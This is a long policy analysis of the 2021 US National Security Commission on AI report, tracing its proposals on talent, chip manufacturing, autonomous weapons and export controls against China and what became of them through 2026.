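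More funding would achieve little without enough skilled people to fund. The number of American-born students entering AI doctoral programmes had not risen since 1990, according to NSCAI's *The Talent Competition*. The commission proposed an education act modelled on the one Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, but it did not think schools alone could close the gap. It also wanted to double the number of employment-based green cards (permanent residence permits) from 140,000 a year. Fewer than half of those went to the workers themselves. Foreigners who earned a science or engineering doctorate at an American university would get a green card without counting towards the cap if they had a job offer and passed a security check.

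The commission thought other countries would find America's advantage in immigration harder to copy than its money or hardware. Many of the people it hoped to attract would be Chinese. Between 85 and 90 percent of the top Chinese doctoral students who came to American universities stayed after graduating, so an easier path to residence would strengthen American laboratories partly by drawing researchers away from China.

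#### Chips

Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. A blockade or a war could therefore cut off the supply to both American companies and the American military.

The commission wanted several sources of advanced chips in the United States, and wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. A generation is a new manufacturing process that usually fits more circuitry into the same area. Schmidt and Work put the federal cost at perhaps $35 billion, close to the $34 billion total for the chip items in the funding table. Chipmakers would also get a tax credit for investing in American factories.

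#### A military ready for AI by 2025

The commission wanted American forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as having personnel with basic digital skills, and the software and networks to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. Under the plan, the Pentagon would define a shared battlefield network by the end of 2021 and set targets for measuring its progress.

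NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* estimated that the Pentagon was spending about $1.5 billion a year on core AI research, with a warning about large margins of error. The commission wanted to raise this to $8 billion. It also wanted 3.4 percent of the defence budget to go to science and technology, up from the roughly 3 percent that commissioners cited in Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The Pentagon would also have to get rid of older systems that were useless in AI-enabled warfare.

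The commission gave the same reason Work had given in 2016, that machines are faster than people. It called defending without AI "an invitation to disaster" and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

### Separating from China in a few places

The commission expected most of the American advantage to come from out-innovating China, but it also wanted to hold China back. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* states that export controls should both keep sensitive equipment out of a competitor's hands and slow the competitor's efforts to build its own industry.

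The commission was selective about which goods to control. It thought restrictions on algorithms would probably fail because algorithms were already widely available, and that sweeping limits on general-purpose chips would hurt the American companies that sold them. It preferred to target the machines that use light to print circuits onto silicon, because none of the leading makers was in China and China was the world's largest importer of chipmaking equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would refuse by default to license sales to China of the two most advanced kinds, which use extreme ultraviolet light or a process called immersion lithography. The detailed proposals for advanced AI chips in NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) were milder. Sellers would certify that the chips were not for uses such as mass surveillance, and would report their sales to China. The controls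 that Washington imposed from 2022 went further.

The commission called this approach "targeted disentanglement", which meant cutting ties in a few sectors that matter for security and leaving most trade and research alone. Chinese investors would have to disclose stakes in sensitive American technology companies, and visa officers would more closely scrutinize researchers from institutions linked to the Chinese military or intelligence services. The commission estimated that Chinese technology theft cost $300 billion to $600 billion a year, but it still saw no need to sever most ties between researchers in the two countries. It argued that American scientists learned from work done in China and that American universities gained from Chinese students.

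Deciding where controls should stop is difficult because almost every part of an AI system has both civilian and military uses, as the commission admitted. Officials can therefore find a security reason to control nearly anything. The commission tried to prevent this with a rule that controls should target "discrete chokepoints" and have the support of allies, but later officials were free to define a chokepoint more broadly.

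#### Two separate dialogues

The commission also wanted regular, high-level talks with China, which it called the Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue. The blueprint for NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* would put the State Department in charge, working with the White House science office. The two governments would look for joint projects on subjects such as climate change, public health and natural disasters, and would exchange staff and data on equal terms. They would also discuss their complaints about supply chains, technical standards, privacy and intellectual property, with a timetable for resolving them.

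None of those subjects would have required either government to slow its own AI development. The commission proposed discussing autonomous weapons in a separate Strategic Security Dialogue, where officials might also agree on confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. It wanted the two dialogues kept apart so that a quarrel over trade, for example, would not end talks about preventing a war. That was sensible, but it left the most important subject to the dialogue less likely to take place, since by the commission's account China had resisted American attempts to start one for nearly a decade.

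### What became law

Congress had put some of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, and it later adopted more. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), which summarises an article in Wired, reports that more than 190 laws that year included the commission's recommendations. Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws in 2021, so the figure must refer to separate provisions. The commission closed that October, and Schmidt funded a think tank with his own money to continue its work, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

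The commission's chipmaking proposals fared best. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, Congress provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, $13 billion for research, and a 25 percent tax credit, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024). The manufacturing money was more than double the grants the commission had requested, but the research money was less than it wanted. A law that Trump signed in July 2025 raised the credit to 35 percent for construction that begins by the end of 2026, according to an update to ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024). The *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* (2024), from the White House's National Science and Technology Council, at least partly answered the commission's call for a national chip strategy.

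The commission was only partly responsible for the chip programme, which had begun under the first Trump administration. The industry was already campaigning for the money. On the day the report came out, the Semiconductor Industry Association welcomed the commission's support in *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021) and asked Congress to fund the programme in full.

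The proposed doubling of research funding did not happen. Peterson (2021) noted that the proposal went well beyond Congress's own recent AI research law. The commission had asked for $200 million a year to expand the national AI research institutes, which received $98 million in fiscal year 2023, according to GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*. The same budget raised AI research funding at the national standards institute by $14 million, while the commission wanted civilian AI research funding as a whole to grow by $2 billion that year. Congress also gave the existing National Science Foundation a new technology directorate instead of creating the National Technology Foundation.

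The House of Representatives passed a competitiveness bill that would have exempted people with advanced science and engineering degrees from the green card caps, as the Institute for Progress reported while the bill was pending. The final law did not include the exemption. In *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (October 2025), Neufeld found that the rules for permanent residence had barely changed since 1990. The United States was still issuing 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, mostly to workers' spouses and children.

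No president has signed the order creating the Technology Competitiveness Council. The closest match to the proposed national strategy is the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes as an industrial and diplomatic strategy ranging from infrastructure to exports. The commission had wanted a permanent body to revise the strategy every year and make agencies' budgets follow it. Without that body, the next administration can drop the plan more easily.

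The allies have only partly followed the commission's plan on chipmaking machines. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP was still urging the Netherlands and Japan to align fully with American controls. CNAS (2025) reported in December that the committee wanted a country-wide ban on sales of immersion lithography tools to China, more than four years after the commission had proposed refusing those sales by default.

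In other areas, Congress has gone beyond targeted disentanglement. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes the defence act of December 2025 as supporting decoupling, meaning a broader economic separation from China. The science and technology dialogue did not appear in the form the commission proposed, and official talks on AI began only in 2024.

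The proposals that lapsed included several that would have alarmed Beijing least. More university research and more green cards would have strengthened the United States without directly depriving Chinese factories of anything, while export controls are meant to deprive them of goods. By adopting the restrictions and neglecting the rest, the American government followed a more confrontational plan than the one the commissioners wrote.

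### The forecast in 2026

Halfway through the commission's decade, the United States still leads. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), written by a later commission with members from industry and government, reports that an American AI company had become the first to be worth $5 trillion and that models such as Anthropic's Mythos were changing the security landscape. This American commission set out to defend American leadership, so it may not be the best judge of it. The Chinese security minister's alarm about Mythos is more convincing, because he had no reason to flatter a competitor.

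The forecast could still prove correct, because China has until 2031 and its developers are only months behind in some areas. Even if China has not moved ahead by then, the forecast will be hard to disprove. It applied only if trends stayed the same, so the commissioners could say that the United States heeded their warning.

The commissioners' explanation of what would decide the contest has proved less accurate. They wrote that a passive approach that relied too heavily on private companies "will not win this strategic competition". The federal government then declined to provide most of the research money, and private companies built the leading models anyway, investing far more in AI than either the federal government or private investors in China. The government was not entirely passive, and its subsidies for chip factories and controls on exports may have helped. Still, the United States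 kept its lead without the civilian research programme that was the largest item in the plan. Schmidt and Work were right to fear that, if AI were left to the market, only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the biggest advances.

It is harder to say whether the military met the goal of being AI-ready by 2025. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, said within days of the report's release that the main obstacles were culture and process, which money alone does not fix. By June 2026 American forces had used AI in at least two operations, in Venezuela and Iran, according to the Atlantic Council. The Pentagon's request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026 also exceeds the commission's $8 billion, though it covers much more than research. But the commission had wanted AI in everyday use across the whole force. *The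 NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that many of the nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for 2026 still aim to speed up adoption, which suggests that Congress did not think the goal had been met.

### Did the plan feed the race?

Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, thought the commission was helping to create the contest it described. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, he compared its warnings to Cold War claims of a weapons "gap", with China replacing the Soviet Union and AI replacing bombers and missiles. He wrote that if Congress adopted the whole programme, the result would be a new arms race "with little end in sight". The commission had complained that China could direct its technology companies while Washington could not, and Klare found it ironic that its remedies, such as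 a digital service academy and a reserve corps of technologists, would make the United States a little more like China.

Klare overstated some of the harm. He feared that military technology would take money from medical research, but the commission wanted to spend four times as much on civilian AI research as on the Pentagon's, and Schmidt had objected to cutting other sciences. Klare also predicted that universities would force out scholars with the slightest connection to China. But the commission had proposed special visa reviews for researchers whose institutions had ties to foreign military or intelligence organisations, and Klare acknowledged that it opposed cutting all scientific links. He had more reason to doubt that officials would apply the reviews so narrowly, and to worry that Chinese scholars would face discrimination even if the rules were carefully drafted.

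His main charge concerns how Beijing would respond. The commissioners asked for a large military programme explicitly because of China, and they proposed to slow Chinese industry on purpose. A Chinese planner who read this would have had good reason to stockpile chips and build up domestic suppliers. Those steps are expected in a security dilemma, and they would have looked to Washington like proof of hostile ambition. Still, the commission did not start the rivalry, since China had announced its own plan to lead the world in AI four years earlier, and nobody has shown that the PLA sped up because of the commission's report.

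The commission replied that investing at home, protecting key technologies and working with allies would let the United States cooperate with China "from a position of strength" where this served American interests. The argument has some merit, since a government that is confident of its lead can more safely make concessions, and a rival that expects to pull ahead soon has little reason to accept limits. The commission also wanted talks to go ahead without waiting for the United States to become stronger. It wanted the science dialogue set up at once and thought the security dialogue had "never been more critical".

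But a lead makes restraint safer only for the country that has it. If China held back while two generations behind in chips, it would be accepting an inferior position, perhaps permanently. Chinese officials could also apply the commission's reasoning to themselves and decide to negotiate seriously only after catching up. The two countries cannot both be ahead, so if each insists on having a lead before it negotiates, neither will agree to hold back.

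The commission also did not say how much strength would be enough. It defined its goal for chips as a lead over China, so any Chinese progress would require more American effort to restore that lead. Because such a target has no end point, it gives China no reason to believe that the United States will ever stop trying to get further ahead.

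## The 2021 commission's case against banning autonomous weapons

The commission wanted American forces to have autonomous weapons but worried that these could start or widen a war by accident. It set out both views in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of its final report. A ban would be a simple form of restraint, and the commission's reasons for opposing one show what a rival would have to prove before the United States felt safe giving up such weapons.

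### Four judgments

The commission judged that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use. Those laws require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. The commission thought machines could help distinguish civilians from combatants, and cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which American forces caused civilian casualties. Commanders would still have to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain.

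In the commission's view, once a person has approved an attack on a target or a group of targets, the weapon may complete the later steps alone. A weapon that spends a long time over a city needs more frequent approval than one under the sea or in space, where there are fewer people and conditions are more predictable. The commission rejected a rule that a human must approve every step, partly because commanders might then switch to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

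The commission also judged that the Pentagon's procedures were good enough to keep these weapons safe and lawful. It based this judgment on legal reviews of new weapons, the lawyers who advise commanders in the field, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Under the directive, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development starts and again before forces receive it.

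The commission found little evidence that Russia or China had procedures as strict as America's, and neither had published anything like the directive. The commissioners pointed to Russian ground robots that had performed poorly in Syria, and to the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone whose maker advertised it as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. They acknowledged that both countries might have secret procedures, so they were partly objecting to the secrecy itself.

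The commission opposed a global treaty banning the development, deployment or use of autonomous weapons. It gave three arguments, some of which have held up better than others since.

### The arguments against a ban

#### No agreed definition

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. By 2021 they had not agreed on a definition. The commission doubted that anyone could define autonomous weapons clearly without including weapons that American forces already had, some of which had used autonomous functions for more than eighty years.

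The Pentagon had written its own definition, however. Its directive covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* quotes it. Getting other countries to agree on the same definition was harder. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, for example, China described the weapons in question as ones that nobody could stop once they had started and that killed indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would have restricted China very little.

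The commission's 2021 objection no longer holds in its original form, because the CCW's expert group adopted a description of autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The description covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The wording still leaves a good deal open, according to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination, which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The final text is looser and requires only that the parts be "operating together". In a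 network where any of several sensors might spot a target and any of several computers might confirm it, it may be impossible to say in advance which machines make up the weapon.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the September text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. That seems fair, since negotiators can refine a rough definition as they go. Sari's examples give reason to expect long arguments over the text, but they don't justify refusing to negotiate.

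#### No way to check compliance

The commission saw no feasible way for states to show each other whether a weapon waits for a human order, because that depends on its software. Foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and governments would be unlikely to allow this because the code could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

This argument has held up best. Even reading the code might not settle the question, since a military could load different software after the inspectors left. Software outside the weapon may also come to make the decision to strike. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, argue that the software commanding many drones at once will soon be able to choose targets without a human operator. An inspector could then take a drone apart and find nothing wrong, because the program that picks its targets runs elsewhere.

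Yet the commission did not insist on verification for every agreement. It recommended a joint pledge on nuclear weapons while admitting that nobody could verify it. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 1995, has no inspections either. The need for verification depends largely on what a country would gain by cheating. Blinding lasers win few battles, but a drone that fires at once may well beat one that waits for permission, so a government would want much better evidence that its rivals were complying before it gave up the faster drone.

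The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to banning particular kinds. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Armies already have reasons to avoid such weapons, so they would lose less if a rival cheated. Türk's other proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would be much harder to accept without inspections.

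#### Promises that might be empty

The commission expected that Russian and Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones". A treaty would then mostly restrain countries that obey international law, including the United States and its allies. If the allies joined while the United States stayed out, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together.

Most of the commission's evidence concerned weapons that no treaty prohibited. Sending an unreliable robot to Syria or exporting an armed drone suggests low standards, but it does not show that a government would break a promise. This argument also depends heavily on the previous one, because if inspectors could catch cheating, Russia or China would face consequences for an empty promise and the United States could stop complying.

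Russia's behaviour at the CCW conference in November 2026 is weak evidence against the commission's case. Its delegates resisted the word "negotiate" into the early hours of the final morning. A government that planned to sign a treaty and ignore it would have had little reason to fight so hard over the wording, so Moscow probably thinks a treaty would put it at some disadvantage. But if Russia refuses to sign, a treaty will restrain it no more than if it signed and cheated.

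The commission noted that Chinese experts in unofficial talks had hesitated to promise that only humans would authorise nuclear strikes. But Xi made that commitment with President Biden in November 2024.

The fear of a split among allies was better founded. In March 2021 the commission reported that no country with an American defence treaty had publicly supported a ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Belgium, a NATO member, is one of seven countries leading the campaign for binding rules. Such rules need not ban every autonomous weapon, but the allies are already divided, even without a treaty.

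### What the commission recommended instead

The commission opposed a ban for the time being but left open the possibility of regulating specific types of technology in autonomous weapons once governments could verify such limits. In the meantime, it made five recommendations.

#### A pledge on nuclear weapons

The commission proposed that the United States state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. If either country refused, the United States would lead an international campaign to condemn the refusal. The commission cited reports that the Soviet-era "dead hand" system could automate a Russian launch. Under this pledge, AI could still help with early warning, for instance by comparing data from several sensors to rule out a false alarm.

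The commissioners described the problem as "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but their reasoning fits an assurance game better. They argued that a country confident that its rivals were not automating their launch systems would have less incentive to automate its own. A separate problem is whether a pledge can create that confidence when nobody can check it. A pledge would also do little to stop a leader who wanted to automate for another reason, such as trusting a machine more than an officer to carry out a launch order, a possibility the commissioners admitted in an endnote.

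#### Talks with China, and what they might produce

The commission proposed a Strategic Security Dialogue with China, in which officials would explain their military doctrines, stress the need for testing, and discuss where each side thought a conventional war might escalate quickly. It hoped the dialogue could grow into a permanent forum on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons, and it suggested two such measures.

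One was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid dangerous encounters. The new agreement would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave. These might cover how close an uncrewed boat may come to a foreign warship, or how it should signal that it has no crew. The agreement would not limit how many uncrewed boats each navy could keep, and each navy could observe how the other's boats behaved without inspecting their code. That makes such an agreement much easier to verify than a ban, though it would probably do more to prevent accidents in peacetime than to restrain either side in a war.

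The other was to build "automated escalation tripwires" into military systems. These would make the software stop and wait for human approval before taking a step that could widen the war, the clearest example being the use of nuclear weapons. An autonomous air defence system might be free to shoot down incoming missiles but need approval before recommending or launching a strike on the base they came from.

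Tripwires raise the same difficulty as a ban, since a rival cannot see them from outside and waiting for a human takes time. But a government has a strong motive to install some whatever its rival does, because it does not want its own computers to start a nuclear war. The harder cases are steps where a few seconds matter and the risk of escalation is less obvious.

#### Standards among allies

The commission wanted the United States and its allies to develop common standards for designing, testing and using autonomous weapons. The standards could build on the Pentagon's directive and on eleven guiding principles that the CCW's expert group had agreed on in 2019. While consulting allies on the standards, American officials would also warn them that joining a ban would make joint operations harder. The standards were therefore partly an alternative to a treaty, and China would not have helped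 write them.

#### Records that inspectors could check

Although the commission thought limits on AI weapons were unverifiable in 2021, it wanted the Defense and Energy departments to work on ways to verify them. It suggested that weapons produce authenticated records of their operation. If one country suspected another of breaking an agreement, it could demand a challenge inspection, in which international inspectors would spot-check the records.

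Such a record, somewhat like an aircraft's flight recorder, might log when a person approved an attack and what the weapon did afterwards, with digital signatures to expose later changes. Inspectors could then check what a weapon had done without reading its code, which the commission expected governments to refuse to allow. But a government that meant to cheat could keep some weapons without recorders. Records of real operations might also reveal tactics, and an inspection after a battle would catch a violation too late to help the side that had lost.

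#### Making weapons harder to steal or copy

Finally, the commission recommended research into features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. It was willing to share some of this technology with Russia and China. As a precedent, it said that in the 1970s the United States had shared with the Soviet Union the technology for coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon.

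The commissioners were not sure that AI had an equivalent to the locks on nuclear weapons. A good lock makes a nuclear weapon safer without making it more destructive, but a technique that makes an AI weapon more reliable might also make it more effective in combat. They also expected these measures to do little about makeshift weapons that terrorists assemble from commercial parts.

### The objections

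Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". In a 2025 report, which Edwards summarises, the group argued that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets, discriminate against vulnerable people and leave nobody accountable when an attack went wrong. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest.

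The commission had already answered some of these objections. It argued that human soldiers misidentify targets too, and that a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives. It also said that the commander who authorised an attack would be accountable for it, while governments would be responsible for testing the weapon properly. The first answer is reasonable, but it depends on evidence about particular weapons in particular places, which the Afghan figures do not provide. The answer on accountability is less convincing when a properly tested weapon behaves in a way that neither its designers nor the commander expected. Everyone may have followed the rules, so it isn't clear whom a court should hold responsible.

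The arms control scholar Michael Klare, who later attacked the commission's wider programme in The Nation, gave a more mixed account in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021). He reported that arms control experts met commission representatives in November 2020. The experts feared that a battle run by AI on both sides could move faster than people could follow and lead to the early use of nuclear weapons. They asked for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. The final report included all three requests in some form.

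The commission accepted much of what these experts said about escalation but disagreed with other arms control advocates about a ban. The two positions are hard to reconcile. In its chapter, the commission warned that competition could push countries to field untested weapons and leave people less time to oversee them. Its wider plan for an AI-ready military by 2025 would add to that pressure, even if American forces tested every weapon as carefully as the commissioners hoped. The commissioners could reply that Russia and China would apply the pressure anyway, and that the United States would be in more danger without these weapons.

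### The Pentagon's directive since 2021

The commission's confidence in the United States rested heavily on Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 with what Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, called "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Commanders and operators must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted that the policy does not cover cyber weapons.

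Horowitz also said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch made the same point as a criticism in SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots*, saying "It's not a policy of self-restraint". By the standard of restraint used here she is right, or nearly so, because the directive does not commit the United States to forgo or delay any weapon, though its approval process might delay one or lead officials to drop it.

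The directive is also easy to change. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The aim, as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes it, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do if the changes shortened testing or weakened human judgment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

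Bondar and Mande welcomed the update for a different reason. They want the directive to cover targeting software as well as drones and missiles, which would bring more systems under review. But they also want American forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is learning from using it in Ukraine. They think Russia's V2U is the closest any country has come to a drone that can do everything by itself.

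The commission treated the directive as evidence that the United States was reliable in a way China could not match. A Chinese planner has less reason to see it that way, because the directive forbids no weapon and a single president could order it rewritten in three months with the stated aim of speeding up deployment.

### The UN talks

In 2023 the CCW's members asked their expert group to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the eventual treaty to go further,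 and in an August working paper it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly (ICRC, 2026).

The United States set out its opposition on 4 November 2026. It proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document, which governments could adopt and update more quickly as technology changed. It said nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. Edwards reports these reasons, which are closer to the commission's first judgment than to its three arguments against a treaty. They would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition and inspectors could check every weapon.

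The CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. At the review conference in Geneva later that month, a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was weakened over the final night. "Protocol" became "instrument", which left open whether the result would be binding. At around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the text no longer contained the word "negotiate" or the prohibitions.

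The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST reports that the conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded that supporters would now have to pursue one elsewhere.

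Governments that want to ban autonomous weapons could write a treaty without the countries that object. Other governments wrote the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage some countries from buying them. But it would not restrain the American and Chinese militaries, and it would leave Washington at odds with any ally that signed, much as the commission feared.

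### The military AI summits

At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), governments endorse non-binding principles on how armed forces should use AI, a much weaker commitment than a treaty. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI, much like the allied standards the commission had recommended. Dozens of governments later endorsed the declaration, but China did not.

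The two countries disagreed at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, where the United States was among about 60 governments that backed a more detailed "blueprint for action" but China did not back it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

The A Coruña text called for human responsibility over AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The Pentagon's directive already required much of this, so signing would have meant little change for the United States. After Seoul, American officials could contrast their own signature with China's refusal, the kind of pressure the commission had advised them to apply over nuclear weapons. They lost that advantage by not signing in 2026.

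## Chip export controls as an attempt to hold China back

The United States can impose export controls without China's agreement, which a treaty limiting AI would need. In October 2022 it began refusing to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them, so that Chinese developers would have less compute whatever their government decided. The United States gave China nothing in return and did not have to trust its government or inspect anything in the country, although it did have to track where the chips went.

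### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, gave its reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) described a broader aim. The United States had previously tried to maintain "relative" advantages over competitors in technologies such as advanced chips, but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible".

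The rule required a licence for any chip that met two conditions. The first was a processing-power score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by length put different chips on one scale. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scored the same as one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

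The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The thousands of chips that train a large model constantly pass results to each other, so slow connections leave them idle.

The export rule covered only chips that had both a fast processor and fast connections to other chips, so a designer could avoid the rule by slowing only the connections. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, which it sold in China until the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection-speed condition in October 2023.

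The rule also restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that could make advanced chips. For processors, this meant the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and anything newer (a smaller number means finer circuitry), and the rule set similar limits for memory chips. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, even when the goods involved were foreign. The chip controls also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology, which was important because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. The bureau would consider licence applications for American and allied companies' factories in China case by case, but would normally refuse the rest.

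### From the H20 to rented chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

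The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits for China, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The government would collect the payment as a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the United States. Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell, remained off limits.

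Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial", as Quaggin reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but it announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

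After four years of American export controls, the Chinese government was one obstacle to chip sales that the United States had approved. It had restricted H200 imports to make the country less dependent on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without its approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

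Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy, by connecting over the internet to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million on the scale of processing power used in 2022, which equals 2,500 chips that just reach the old threshold, or roughly 760 H200s. This limit leaves room for ordinary business use but not for training one of the largest models.

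Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials thought smugglers were especially likely to divert chips from there to China. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt.

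### How much compute still reaches China

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that the United States led in total compute and warned that cloud services could let Chinese users reach advanced compute outside China.

Renting appears to weaken the export controls much more than smuggling does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). These percentages do not show how much compute China would have in total or how that compares with the American amount, but they suggest that the November rule, if officials enforce it well, could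 deprive China of more compute than a complete end to smuggling would.

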